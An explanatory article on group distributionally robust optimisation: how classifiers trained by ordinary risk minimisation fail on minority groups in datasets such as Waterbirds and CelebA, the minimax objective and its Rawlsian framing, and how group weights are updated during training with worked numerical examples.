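# Group DRO: training neural networks to minimise the loss of the worst-off group

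## Models that do well on average and fail on some groups

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) is a way of training a machine-learning model on data divided into known groups. It aims to minimise the model's error on the worst-off group, whereas ordinary training aims to minimise the average error over all the data. Researchers use it mostly for classifiers, models that assign each input to one of a few classes, when a classifier could score well overall with a rule that fails on some minority of inputs.

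A common test case is Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures that Sagawa, Koh and colleagues built to study this kind of failure in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). The task is to tell waterbirds (such as gulls, pelicans and mallards) from landbirds (every other species in the collection). The researchers cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a background of either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training data, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water, 95% of the landbirds on land, and the rest on the opposite background.

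### What ordinary training minimises

The classifier is a neural network, a function with many adjustable parameters that takes in a picture and outputs a probability for each class. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce a *loss*, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the correct class's probability. For a picture of a gull, the loss is about 0.105 if the network gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gives a probability of 0.1. *Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), the ordinary way to train, looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over all the training examples.

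People usually care about accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier gets right. Accuracy changes in jumps as the parameters change, which makes it hard to optimise directly, so training minimises the loss instead. *Test accuracy* is accuracy on pictures not used in training. Those pictures normally come from the same source as the training pictures, so a rule that happens to work in that source will also score well on the test.

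Waterbirds shows how far this can go wrong. Bird type and background give four combinations, and each combination is a *group*. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, list the sizes of the four groups in the training set, which add up to 4,795 pictures:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
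| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

(Anyone who goes on to the literature may meet these numbers with "land" and "water" exchanged, for the birds and the backgrounds alike. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2022), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, print 3,498 waterbirds on water and 56 landbirds on water. The paper that introduced the dataset is explicit that the group of 56 is waterbirds on land.)

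Suppose a classifier ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever the background is water and "landbird" whenever it is land. It is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training pictures, or 95.0%. Its accuracy is 100% on landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, but 0% on landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. The average is still 95% because the two failing groups contain only 240 pictures, 5% of the data. The background is informative in this dataset, since answering "landbird" to everything would be right only 76.8% of the time.

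A *spurious correlation* is a link between an input attribute and the label that holds in most of the training data but fails in some groups. In Waterbirds, the spurious attribute is the background. That dataset is artificial, but the same pattern is easy to find in ordinary photographs. *MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of cows and camels. Most pictures of cows show green fields and most pictures of camels show desert, so a classifier can learn to rely on the scenery and then fail on a cow outside a green field.

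ERM doesn't correct this by itself, mainly because a small group hardly affects an average. The 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training set. Suppose a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on every other picture but only 0.1 on these 56, so that it gets the entire group wrong. The average loss is then about 0.131, compared with 0.105 if the probability were 0.9 on these 56 as well. Raising the probability from 0.90 to a little over 0.93 on each of the 3,498 easy pictures of landbirds on land would reduce the average loss by as much as getting every waterbird on land right.

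### Measuring the worst group

*Worst-group accuracy* is the test accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. For the background-only classifier it is 0%. The measure is useful because a classifier may later be used on a different mix of the same four groups. Its accuracy on any such mix is a weighted average of the four group accuracies, so it can't be lower than the worst-group accuracy, as long as the pictures inside each group stay the same in kind.

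Worst-group accuracy is also noisy when the worst group is tiny, so Sagawa and colleagues split each bird type evenly between the two backgrounds in the validation set (the data used for choosing settings) and the test set. On an evenly split test set, the background-only classifier would score 50%. To get an average that reflects the training data, they weight each group's test accuracy by its share of the training set, which brings the figure back up to 95%. Roder and Schweighofer report unweighted accuracy, so average accuracies on Waterbirds are not always comparable between papers, though this difference doesn't affect worst-group accuracies.

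Trained networks lean towards the background-only rule without following it completely. The ERM network in Sagawa and colleagues' conference slides misclassified 3% of pictures on average and 40% of waterbirds on land. Much larger general-purpose models can show a gap too. Roder and Schweighofer found that the vision-language model Qwen3-VL, with no training on Waterbirds and a prompt telling it to ignore the background, scored 86.5% overall and 70.6% on its worst group.

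Most modern networks are *overparameterised*, meaning large enough to fit every training example, with a training loss near zero. Such a network makes no mistakes on the 240 awkward training pictures, but it can still depend on the background. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) give an intuitive explanation in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. The network can use the background for the 4,555 pictures where the background works and memorise the other 240, fitting them through patterns that do not carry over to new pictures. Relying on the bird might require more memorising, if the bird is harder to read from the image, and they argue that training tends to favour solutions that memorise fewer examples. The network then reaches 100% accuracy on every group in the training set, but it labels a new picture of a gull in a forest "landbird"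 because the memorised patterns do not help there.

This is awkward for any method that works by looking at training losses, because those losses contain almost no sign of the problem.

### Three other datasets

Much of the evidence on group DRO comes from Waterbirds and three larger datasets. The group sizes below are the training counts that Idrissi and colleagues report.

| Dataset | Attribute | Label | Examples with the attribute | Examples without it |
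|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Person is a man | Blond | 1,387 | 22,880 |
| | | Not blond | 66,874 | 71,629 |
| MultiNLI | Negation word in second sentence | Contradiction | 11,158 | 57,498 |
| | | Entailment | 1,521 | 67,376 |
| | | Neutral | 1,992 | 66,630 |
| CivilComments (coarse version) | Comment mentions a demographic identity | Non-toxic | 90,337 | 148,186 |
| | | Toxic | 17,784 | 12,731 |

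CelebA contains 162,770 training photographs of celebrities' faces, and the task is to predict whether the person has blond hair. The smallest group is blond men, at 0.85% of the data. Gender is a much weaker cue here than the background in Waterbirds. A rule that called every woman blond and every man dark-haired would be right only 55% of the time, compared with 85% for calling everybody dark-haired. The data do support a lean towards "dark" for men, since 2% of the men are blond against 24% of the women, and the resulting errors fall on blond men.

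MultiNLI consists of 206,175 pairs of sentences. The classifier has to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. When the second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", the pair is a contradiction 76% of the time, so a classifier can learn to predict contradiction whenever it sees one of these words. Combining the three labels with the presence or absence of a negation word gives six groups. The smallest group, entailment with a negation word, has 1,521 pairs. About 7% of pairs contain one of the four words, so this shortcut applies to far less of the data than the one in Waterbirds.

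CivilComments is a dataset of comments on online articles, used to train classifiers to detect toxic ones. The version most relevant to group DRO has 269,038 training comments and comes from *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of datasets whose test data differ from their training data. Comments that mention a demographic identity are toxic about twice as often as the rest (16.4% against 7.9%), so a classifier can learn to treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity. *WILDS* tracks eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. It measures accuracy separately on the toxic and non-toxic comments that mention each identity, which makes 16 groups. These groups overlap because one comment can mention several identities, but basic group DRO puts each training example in exactly one group. Idrissi and colleagues therefore train group DRO on the coarser four-group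 version in the table, which divides comments by whether they are toxic and whether they mention any of the eight identities.

### What the method has to know

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. Sagawa and colleagues write the training data as triplets (x, y, g), where x is the input, y the label and g the group. The group label affects only how much each example's loss counts during training. The network never receives it as an input, so the trained classifier needs only x at test time, just like one trained with ERM.

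The work needed to label groups depends on the dataset. In Waterbirds it takes no extra work, since the people who made the pictures chose the backgrounds. In MultiNLI a search for four words is enough, and CelebA's photographs already come with a gender annotation. CivilComments took more work, because people had to read the comments and mark which identities they mention. The original collection has about 1.5 million further training comments with a toxicity label but no identity labels, and *WILDS* left them out. In all four datasets, somebody also had to suspect the attribute beforehand, so the group labels don't address shortcuts that nobody has thought of.

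### Where the idea came from

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which is older and more general than group DRO, trains a model to minimise its worst-case loss over a set of possible data distributions. In one well-studied version, the set contains every distribution within some distance of the training data. This amounts to training on the worst reweighting of individual examples that the distance allows.

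In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2018), Hu, Niu and colleagues proved that this achieves very little for classification. If the loss is the number of mistakes, an adversary of this kind moves weight onto the examples the classifier gets wrong, and the worst-case error depends only on how many of those there are. The classifier with fewer mistakes overall therefore also does better in the worst case, unless the budget is so large that both reach 100% error. By this criterion, the background-only classifier on Waterbirds, with its 240 mistakes, would beat a classifier that looked at the bird and made 300 mistakes, spread evenly at about 6% of each group.

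To fix this, Hu and colleagues had the user sort the training examples into groups and let the adversary change only the weights of whole groups. They still limited how far those weights could move. Without a limit, the worst case is the worst group, where the classifier that looks at the bird has about 6% error and the one that looks only at the background has 100%.

Their experiments used linear models. Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, applied the group-based approach to neural language models. They used topics such as news or restaurant reviews as the groups and trained for the worst mixture of topics. Later that year, Sagawa and colleagues applied group DRO to overparameterised classifiers, where it helped little until they also kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly.

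## From the max-min rule to a game over group weights

Group DRO scores a model by its loss on the group where it does worst. This applies a general rule called *max-min*, or *maximin*, which is to pick the option whose worst outcome is best. The name fits outcomes that are benefits, because the rule then maximises a minimum. When the outcomes are losses, the rule minimises a maximum and is usually called *minimax*.

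In work published between 1939 and 1950, the statistician Abraham Wald turned the rule into a general model of decisions. One player picks a decision. A second player, who stands for uncertainty, sees the decision and picks the state of the world in which it turns out worst. The model contains no probabilities, so it suits somebody who can list what might happen but can't say how likely any of it is. Following it may mean giving up a lot in ordinary conditions to avoid a bad outcome that is very unlikely.

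The philosopher John Rawls proposed a similar-looking standard for a just society in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). His *difference principle* requires social and economic inequalities to work "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged". A society should therefore choose the feasible economic system under which its worst-off class does best.

### Accuracy as something to distribute

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to machine learning in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. They treated predictive accuracy as a resource to allocate and called their work a "direct instantiation" of Rawls's theory. They were concerned with services like speech recognition, which can work well on average but badly for people with a minority accent.

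They also borrowed Rawls's argument that an arrangement which does its best for the worst-off group would be stable, because that group has reason to support it. In Hashimoto and colleagues' setting, users who get bad predictions leave. The next round of training data contains fewer people like them, and the next model does worse on those who remain. In one simulation, two groups started with equal numbers and similar accuracy. After 500 rounds of retraining with ERM, one group had almost vanished from the data.

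They then tried a worst-case method on text autocompletion, using tweets in African-American English (the minority dialect) and Standard American English. Crowdworkers retyped tweets using the different systems and said whether they would keep using each system, and the researchers used the answers to simulate the user base. Compared with ERM, the worst-case method raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and its retention from 0.7 to 0.85, but made results slightly worse for the majority.

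The analogy with Rawls is limited. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence* explains, the difference principle governs how economic institutions distribute income, wealth, powers and positions of office, and the "least advantaged" are the lowest income class. The principle also applies only within a system that already protects basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. A classifier's loss is not one of the goods it distributes, and minimising that loss does not secure those liberties or opportunities.

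Applying the rule to one system at a time can even leave every group worse off. Suppose two groups of people both depend on two systems. Each system can use either a model with a loss of 0.5 for both groups or a model with a loss of 0.6 for one group and 0.1 for the other. Minimax picks the first model both times, so each group has a total loss of 1.0. If the second model disadvantages a different group in each system, choosing it both times would give each group a total loss of only 0.7.

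Rigobon (2023), in *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness*, points out that minimising the largest group average is Rawlsian between groups but utilitarian within them, so one member of a group can do very badly if the others do well enough to compensate. Rigobon argues that taking the maximum over individuals would be closer to Rawls but would let a few outliers determine the whole model.

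In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), Rawls called the maximin criterion of equity and the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty "two very different things". His main argument for the difference principle was reciprocity, the idea that the better-off should not gain at the expense of the worse-off. *MinMax fairness* (Barsotti and Koçer, 2022) does start from Rawls's theory in proposing a remedy for algorithmic bias, but most uses of group DRO don't need a theory of justice. Mislabelling a gull in a forest, for example, is not an injustice to anyone. The concern there is that the mix of groups may change, which is the kind of uncertainty Wald's model deals with.

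When the groups consist of people, the method is open to the usual objections to Rawls's max-min rule, as Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge. One is that the rule is extremely averse to risk. Another, from the economist John Harsanyi, is that a utilitarian can already favour the badly off by giving further gains less value the better off the recipient is.

### The objective and a small example

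Write θ for a model's parameters and L_g(θ) for its average loss on group g. ERM minimises the average of these losses, with each group counted in proportion to its size. Group DRO solves

**min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ).**

The inner maximum selects the worst group for a given model, and the outer minimum selects the model whose worst group has the lowest loss. As in Wald's game, the model comes first and the adversary second. Group sizes do not appear in the objective. In training, L_g is the average loss over the group's training examples. The example below ignores the difference between this average and the loss on new examples.

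Suppose the "model" is a single number t, which serves as the prediction for everybody, and the loss is the squared error. Group A makes up 90% of the population, and the true value for its members is always 0. Group B makes up the other 10%. Half its members have a true value of about 0.29 and half about 1.71, which gives an average of 1 and a variance of 0.5. The group losses are then

**L_A = t² and L_B = (t − 1)² + 0.5.**

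No value of t gets group B's loss below 0.5. (Some versions of the objective subtract an unavoidable loss like this one, which matters for the choice of groups.)

ERM minimises 0.9t² + 0.1((t − 1)² + 0.5), and the solution is t = 0.1, the population average. If group B instead has weight q in the loss and group A has weight 1 − q, the solution is always t = q. That makes it easy to compare weightings:

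| Weight on B | Best t | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ERM) | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.31 |
| 0.5 (equal weights) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0.5625 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The minimax solution is t = 0.75. Between 0 and 1, raising t increases A's loss and reduces B's, so the larger loss is smallest when the two are equal. Setting t² = (t − 1)² + 0.5 gives 2t = 1.5. Equal weights are a large improvement on ERM here but don't reach the minimax solution, because they correct for group B's smaller size but not for its greater difficulty.

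The improvement for B raises the average loss over the actual population from 0.14 with ERM to 0.5625 at the minimax solution, about four times as much. The minimax model has the lower average loss only if B's share grows from 10% to more than 42.5%, where ERM's average loss, 0.01 + 1.3 times B's share, reaches 0.5625. Someone who is confident that the mix will never move that far, and who doesn't care about the groups separately, has no reason to use group DRO on this problem.

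### From the worst group to the worst mixture

The maximum over groups has an equivalent form that is easier to work with. Let the adversary choose a vector of group weights q = (q₁, …, q_m), non-negative and summing to 1, instead of a single group. The set of all such vectors is the *simplex*. With two groups it is a line segment, with three a triangle, and each corner puts all the weight on one group. The new objective is

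**min over θ of max over q of q₁L₁(θ) + … + q_mL_m(θ).**

Maximising over group weights instead of single groups doesn't change the value. For a fixed θ, the sum is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The adversary can reach the largest loss by putting all the weight on the group that has it, which is a corner of the simplex. The two maxima are therefore equal for every θ, and the same θ minimises both. More generally, a linear function on a simplex always reaches its maximum at a corner. If several groups tie for worst, any mixture of those groups reaches the maximum too.

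Sagawa and colleagues start from the mixtures and derive the maximum over groups from them. They treat each q as a possible test distribution in which group g makes up a share q_g of the data, and group DRO minimises the expected loss on the worst such distribution. Protecting the worst group is therefore the same as preparing for every possible mix of the groups. In the example, the expected loss at t = 0.75 is 0.5625 for every mix, while with the ERM solution it ranges from 0.01 to 1.31 depending on the mix.

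The weights also let the adversary shift gradually between groups. Without them, it has to switch abruptly at t = 0.75, where the worst group changes from B to A as t increases. The slope of the worst-group loss jumps from −0.5 to 1.5 at that point, so a procedure that always trains on the current worst group tends to move t back and forth across it. The weighted loss is smooth in both t and q. With a weight of 0.25 on A and 0.75 on B, the two groups' slopes cancel at t = 0.75, because 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.75 × 0.5.

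That pair of choices is a *saddle point*, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. The model can't reduce the weighted loss, since t = 0.75 is the best reply to these weights. The adversary can't increase it, because both groups have the same loss. If the adversary could only choose single groups, this example would have no saddle point. The model's best reply to all weight on B is t = 1, which makes A the worse group, so the adversary would switch to A. The model's best reply would then be t = 0, which makes B the worse group.

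*Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond* (Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka, 2022) treats the problem as a two-player zero-sum game of this kind, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. During training, the players take turns adjusting θ and q in small steps.

Capping the weights in the game makes the objective less strict. Soma and colleagues propose this for data with a few "outlier" groups, which could otherwise determine the whole solution, particularly if an algorithm created the groups. If no group can have more than 1/k of the weight, the adversary's best choice is to spread it evenly over the k worst groups, and the model minimises the average of their losses. The cap can also be milder. In the running example, a cap of 0.6 gives t = 0.6, with losses of 0.36 on A and 0.66 on B.

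Rigobon gives another compromise, which replaces the maximum with (1/λ) log of the average of exp(λL_g) over the groups. As λ approaches 0, this becomes the plain average of the group losses, and as λ grows, it approaches the maximum. In the example, λ = 1 gives t ≈ 0.583 and λ = 10 gives t ≈ 0.706. Either compromise lets the user decide how much to sacrifice for the worst group, but it adds one more setting to choose.

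### Why the adversary reweights groups and not examples

In the older approach to DRO, the adversary can choose any distribution in a *ball* around the training data, whose radius limits how far the distribution can be from the data. Hu and colleagues' objection to this approach concerned classification error. The running example shows a related problem with squared error.

Hashimoto and colleagues used a ball because they did not know which group each user belonged to. They measured distance with the *chi-square divergence*, which is computed by taking the ratio of the new probability to the old one for each example, subtracting 1, squaring the result, and averaging over the old distribution. They proved that if a minority makes up a share α of the data, the worst-case loss over a ball of radius (1/α − 1)² is at least as high as the minority's loss. Minimising the worst-case loss therefore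 limits the minority's loss, even if nobody knows who is in the minority.

For a 10% group, their radius is 81, but a radius of 9 would be enough. Moving all the probability onto the group multiplies the probability of its members by 10 and reduces every other example's to 0, so the divergence is 0.1 × 9² + 0.9 × 1² = 9. Moving all the probability onto any other tenth of the data gives the same divergence, so a ball large enough to contain the group's distribution must also contain a distribution made up of the hardest tenth of all examples, whatever group they come from.

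In the running example, this adversary can ignore the half of group B with a true value of 0.29 and divide its weight equally between group A and the people at 1.71. That distribution has a divergence of about 4.3, well inside the ball. The model's best response is t ≈ 0.854, halfway between 0 and 1.71. Group A is then the worst group, with a loss of 0.729. This is noticeably higher than the worst group's loss under group DRO, because t is chosen for a population that is missing half of B. Hashimoto and colleagues expect their bound to be tight when everyone in a group has the same loss. They describe the worst case for their method as a small set of high-loss people inside a group that does well on average.

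The same calculation for Waterbirds gives a radius of about 85, since the smallest group is 56 pictures out of 4,795. The ball would contain every possible selection of 56 pictures, including the 56 that are most confusing or most badly mislabelled. Group DRO's adversary chooses only three numbers there, because its four weights must sum to 1. Sagawa and colleagues describe the difference as a wider radius with fewer degrees of freedom, meaning that the adversary can move very far from the training data but only in directions the user has specified. Shrinking the ball doesn't help much, because they note that with a radius on the order of one divided by the number of examples, DRO merely acts as a *regulariser*, a mild restraint on how closely the model fits the data.

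Choosing a different distance doesn't necessarily help either. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces*, Chen, Shi and Soh (2026) give an example using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. The ball is centred on an estimate from 40 observations. The true distribution is at a squared distance of 0.03396 from the centre, and a misleading distribution, which leaves out part of the true one's range, is at 0.03329. Any ball around this centre that contains the true distribution therefore also contains the misleading one. Another distance that they propose does separate the two, so the example shows only that the shape of the set matters as well as its size. Group DRO is one of several special cases of their framework.

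Known groups let the user choose that shape directly, but they give no protection against changes within a group, such as a new kind of forest behind the same birds. A ball around the individual examples may give some protection against such changes.

### Whether fixed weights could do the same job

The minimax solution in the example also solves an ordinary weighted training problem, with weights of 0.25 and 0.75. If this were always true, anyone who knew the right weights could train without the adversary. Sagawa and colleagues prove that such weights exist when the loss is convex. A function is *convex* if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, as with t².

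Their Proposition 1 assumes that the loss is continuous and convex in θ, and that the sets of allowed models and allowed test distributions are convex and compact (for ordinary parameter vectors, compact means bounded and including the boundary). Under these assumptions, if θ* minimises the worst-case loss, then it also minimises the ordinary expected loss under some distribution in the allowed set. For group DRO, that distribution is a mixture of the groups with some weights q*.

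The argument compares two versions of the game. Write F(θ, q) for the weighted loss. If the adversary has to move first, the best it can guarantee is the maximum over q of the minimum over θ of F. If it moves second, it gets the minimum over θ of the maximum over q. Moving second is never a disadvantage, so the first value is at most equal to the second. Under the assumptions above, a minimax theorem says that they are equal. Now let q* be the adversary's best choice when it moves first, and θ* the model's best choice when the model does. Then

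**min over θ of F(θ, q*) ≤ F(θ*, q*) ≤ max over q of F(θ*, q).**

The left end is the value of the first game and the right end is the value of the second. These two values are equal, so the middle must equal both. So θ* achieves the minimum on the left, meaning it minimises the weighted loss when the weights are fixed at q*.

In the running example, the lowest weighted loss the model can reach when B has weight q is 1.5q − q². This peaks at q = 0.75, where it equals the minimax value, 0.5625. Putting more weight on B would not help the adversary because the model would adapt.

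Under the proposition, θ* is a minimiser of the weighted loss, but not necessarily the only one. Hashimoto and colleagues discuss an example with absolute error as the loss and two groups whose true values are −1 and 1. The minimax prediction is 0. With equal weights, every prediction from −1 to 1 has the same weighted loss. With unequal weights, the best prediction is the value of the group with the larger weight, so no fixed weights make 0 the only minimiser.

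Neural networks have a more basic problem, since their loss is not convex in the parameters. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample with two equally common data points and a model with one parameter between 0 and 1. The minimax solution has a worst loss of 0.6. Minimising the weighted loss, with any weights on the two points, gives a different model with a worst loss of 1.0.

An example with three models shows how this can happen. Suppose model X has losses of 0 and 1 on the two points, model Y has 1 and 0, and model Z has 0.6 on both. Z is the minimax choice, and its weighted loss is 0.6 whatever the weights. But one of the two points must have a weight of 0.5 or less, and the model with a loss of 1 on that point has a weighted loss of at most 0.5. X or Y therefore always has a lower weighted loss than Z, so weighted training never selects Z. With a convex loss, some model between X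 and Y would have losses of at most 0.5 on both points, and Z would not be the minimax choice.

The counterexample is artificial, so it doesn't show how often real networks behave like this. But it does show that good fixed weights aren't guaranteed to exist, so common choices such as the inverse of each group's size are only rules of thumb. Sagawa and colleagues add that under some regularity conditions, θ* is still a *stationary point* for some weights, meaning that the slope of the weighted loss is zero there. This is a weaker property than being a minimum, since the slope is also zero at a maximum. Even when suitable weights exist, finding them is as hard as solving the original problem, because they depend on how low each group's loss can go at the expense of the others.

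Group DRO therefore adjusts the weights while it trains the model. This removes the need to know the weights in advance, but it doesn't fully solve the problem in the non-convex case. With models X, Y and Z, an adversary that chooses the weights before the model is chosen can guarantee a loss of only 0.5, while one that chooses them afterwards gets 0.6. The game has no saddle point, so the weights and the model could keep changing in response to each other without training ever settling on Z.

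## How the group weights are updated during training

Networks train on small samples of data because computing the loss on every training example before each adjustment would take too long. A small sample gives only a noisy estimate of each group's loss. The highest estimate tends to be too high and often belongs to the wrong group, which makes it hard to train directly on the worst-off group. Sagawa and colleagues instead train on a weighted sum of the group losses, because errors in the individual estimates average out over many samples. Their algorithm keeps the weights from one step to the next and changes them a little each time.

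### One step of the algorithm

Algorithm 1 in their paper has two step sizes, η_q for the group weights and η_θ for the model. It starts with a model and a set of weights, normally 1/m for each of the m groups, and repeats five operations:

1. Draw a group g at random, with every group equally likely.
2. Draw an example (x, y) from that group and compute the model's loss ℓ on it.
3. Multiply the group's weight q_g by exp(η_q ℓ), leaving the other weights alone.
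4. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. Change the model's parameters by −η_θ q_g times the gradient of ℓ.

The *gradient* is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each parameter. The last operation is a step of stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, except for the factor q_g.

Suppose that η_q is 0.01, the four Waterbirds groups each have a weight of 0.25, and the algorithm draws an image of a waterbird on land with a loss of 2.3. The algorithm multiplies that group's weight by exp(0.023), about 1.023, which raises it to 0.2558. After the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, that weight is 0.2543 and the other three are each 0.2486. The algorithm then updates the model with a gradient step scaled by 0.2543.

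The first operation chooses each group with equal probability, which matters because drawing examples in proportion to group size would increase the weights of larger groups more often. Landbirds on land outnumber waterbirds on land by 62 to 1, so the weight on waterbirds on land would grow faster only if their average loss were more than 62 times as high. The adversary would shift weight towards the group with the largest total loss, which is usually a large group.

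### Where the exponential comes from

The weighted loss is q₁L₁ + … + q_mL_m, so its slope with respect to q_g is L_g. Plain gradient ascent would add η_q L_g to each weight q_g. The weights would then sum to more than 1, so a further step would be needed to move them to the nearest point on the simplex.

*Mirror ascent* chooses the new weights by a compromise instead. If the old weights are p₁, …, p_m, the new ones maximise

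**η_q (q₁L₁ + … + q_mL_m) − [q₁ log(q₁/p₁) + … + q_m log(q_m/p_m)]**

among all weights that sum to 1. The first part is larger when high-loss groups have more weight. The part in square brackets is the *relative entropy* between the new weights and the old ones, which is zero if nothing changes and positive otherwise, so it discourages large moves.

To solve this, subtract μ(q₁ + … + q_m − 1), where μ is a Lagrange multiplier that enforces the sum, and set the slope with respect to each q_g to zero:

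**η_q L_g − log(q_g/p_g) − 1 − μ = 0.**

Rearranging gives

**q_g = p_g exp(η_q L_g) × exp(−1 − μ).**

The last factor is the same for every group and makes the weights sum to 1. The result is the multiplication and rescaling in Algorithm 1. The solution is a maximum because the expression is concave in q. The update is called *exponentiated gradient ascent* and is not specific to group DRO. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) uses the same argument to fit the mixture weights of a probability model, and *Online Learning* (2019) gives the minimising version as an example of mirror descent on the simplex.

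At each step, Algorithm 1 computes one loss, for a randomly drawn group, and uses zero for the others. Over the random draws, these values average to 1/m times the true slope for every group, which only makes the effective step size smaller.

Repeating the update multiplies the exponentials together, which adds up the losses inside them. If S_g is the sum of all the losses used to update group g so far, and the weights started out equal, then

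**q_g = exp(η_q S_g) / [exp(η_q S₁) + … + exp(η_q S_m)].**

The intermediate rescalings cancel because each multiplies every weight by the same number. The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) states more generally that updating from the latest weights and updating from the running total are the same algorithm on the simplex.

In this formula, only differences between groups matter, since adding the same amount to every S_g leaves the weights unchanged. Old losses count as much as recent ones. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the weights as an exponential moving average, but in a moving average the influence of old losses would shrink over time. Suppose one group has a loss of 2.0 for 100 updates while another has 0.4, which puts the first group's total 160 ahead. If the first group's loss then drops to 0.3 and the other stays at 0.4, their weights take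 another 1,600 updates to become equal again.

### How fast the weights move

If four groups have constant losses of 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 and 2.0, and the step size is 0.01, then after 100 updates of each group the exponents are 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 and 2.0. The exponentials are about 1.11, 1.49, 2.46 and 7.39, and dividing them by their sum, 12.45, gives weights of about 0.09, 0.12, 0.20 and 0.59. The worst group has more than half the weight, but the other three still contribute to the training loss.

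With constant losses, the result depends only on the step size multiplied by the number of updates:

| Step size | Updates of each group | Loss 0.1 | Loss 0.4 | Loss 0.9 | Loss 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.231 | 0.238 | 0.251 | 0.280 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.089 | 0.120 | 0.198 | 0.594 |
| 0.01 | 300 | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.954 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

(The zeros are rounded, since an exponential never reaches zero. Plain gradient ascent with a step size of 0.01 would put literally all the weight on the worst group after 91 updates.)

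A very small step size leaves the weights nearly equal, and group DRO becomes training on a balanced mix of the groups. A very large step size puts almost all the weight on a single group and makes the weights sensitive to noise. For example, if one mislabelled picture raises a group's estimated loss to 5, then before rescaling, a step size of 0.01 increases the group's weight by about 5%, while a step size of 1 multiplies it by about 148.

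In real training the losses change as the model responds, so the table shows only how quickly the adversary can change the weights. That speed also depends on the size of the dataset, because Sagawa and colleagues' released code updates the weights once per batch of examples, with a default step size of 0.01. With batches of 128, an *epoch* (a run through as many examples as the training set contains) takes 38 batches on Waterbirds and 1,272 on CelebA. If one group's loss stays 0.5 above another's for an epoch, its weight relative to the other's grows by a factor of about 1.2 on Waterbirds and nearly 600 on CelebA. Some of the runs in their paper lasted only one epoch. In such a run on Waterbirds at the default step size, the weights can't move far from equal, so most of the benefit over ERM must come from balancing the groups.

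### Why not pick the worst group outright

The earlier algorithm of Oren and colleagues, for language models, recalculates the weights from scratch at every step. It tracks the average past loss for each topic, ranks the topics by that loss, and gives those with the highest losses the maximum weight allowed, which is each topic's share of the training data divided by a setting α.

Suppose three topics make up 20%, 70% and 10% of the data, their average losses are 40, 30 and 60, and α is 0.2. The third topic has the highest loss, so it gets its maximum weight, 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. The first topic gets the remaining 0.5, and the second gets nothing, so its examples don't affect the model's update. If the second topic's average loss later rose to just above 40, the entire 0.5 would move from the first topic to the second. When α is no larger than the smallest topic's share, the cap has no effect and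 all the weight goes to the topic with the highest loss.

Jumps like this are especially likely near the solution. Minimax training tends to equalise the losses of the worst groups, and once they are nearly equal, noise can change which one is highest. A rule that always picks the worst group then keeps pushing the model back and forth, as in the two-group example from the previous section. With exponentiated gradient ascent and a step size of 0.01, if one group's loss is 0.1 higher than another's, the ratio of its weight to the other's grows by only 0.1% per update. Once the losses are equal, the weights can also stay at the values the solution requires, such as 0.25 and 0.75 in the two-group example.

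Oren and colleagues acknowledged that their method could be unstable at small α, so they made three changes. They never set α below 0.2, kept every topic's weight to at least 0.1 times its share of the data, and averaged past losses in a way that favoured recent ones. With these changes, training reliably reached similar validation losses. Sagawa and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the earlier paper, still saw instability in some settings, though they give no figures. They call the gradual update the key improvement, important both for stability and for proving that the algorithm converges.

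The two rules are closely related because, as the step size η_q grows, exponentiated gradient ascent moves all the weight to the group with the largest accumulated loss. A very large step size therefore brings back the jumps.

### Batches, sampling and missing groups

Sagawa and colleagues used batches of 128 pictures for the image datasets and 32 sentence pairs for MultiNLI, instead of single examples. *CTC-DRO* (2025), a paper on speech recognition, writes out the batch version of the algorithm. For each group in the batch, the algorithm averages the loss over that group's examples and multiplies the group's weight by the exponential of η_q times this average. It then rescales the weights, and the model takes one step on the weighted sum of these averages. Every group in the batch is updated, so updating each of four groups 100 times takes about 100 batches, compared with about 400 steps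 of Algorithm 1.

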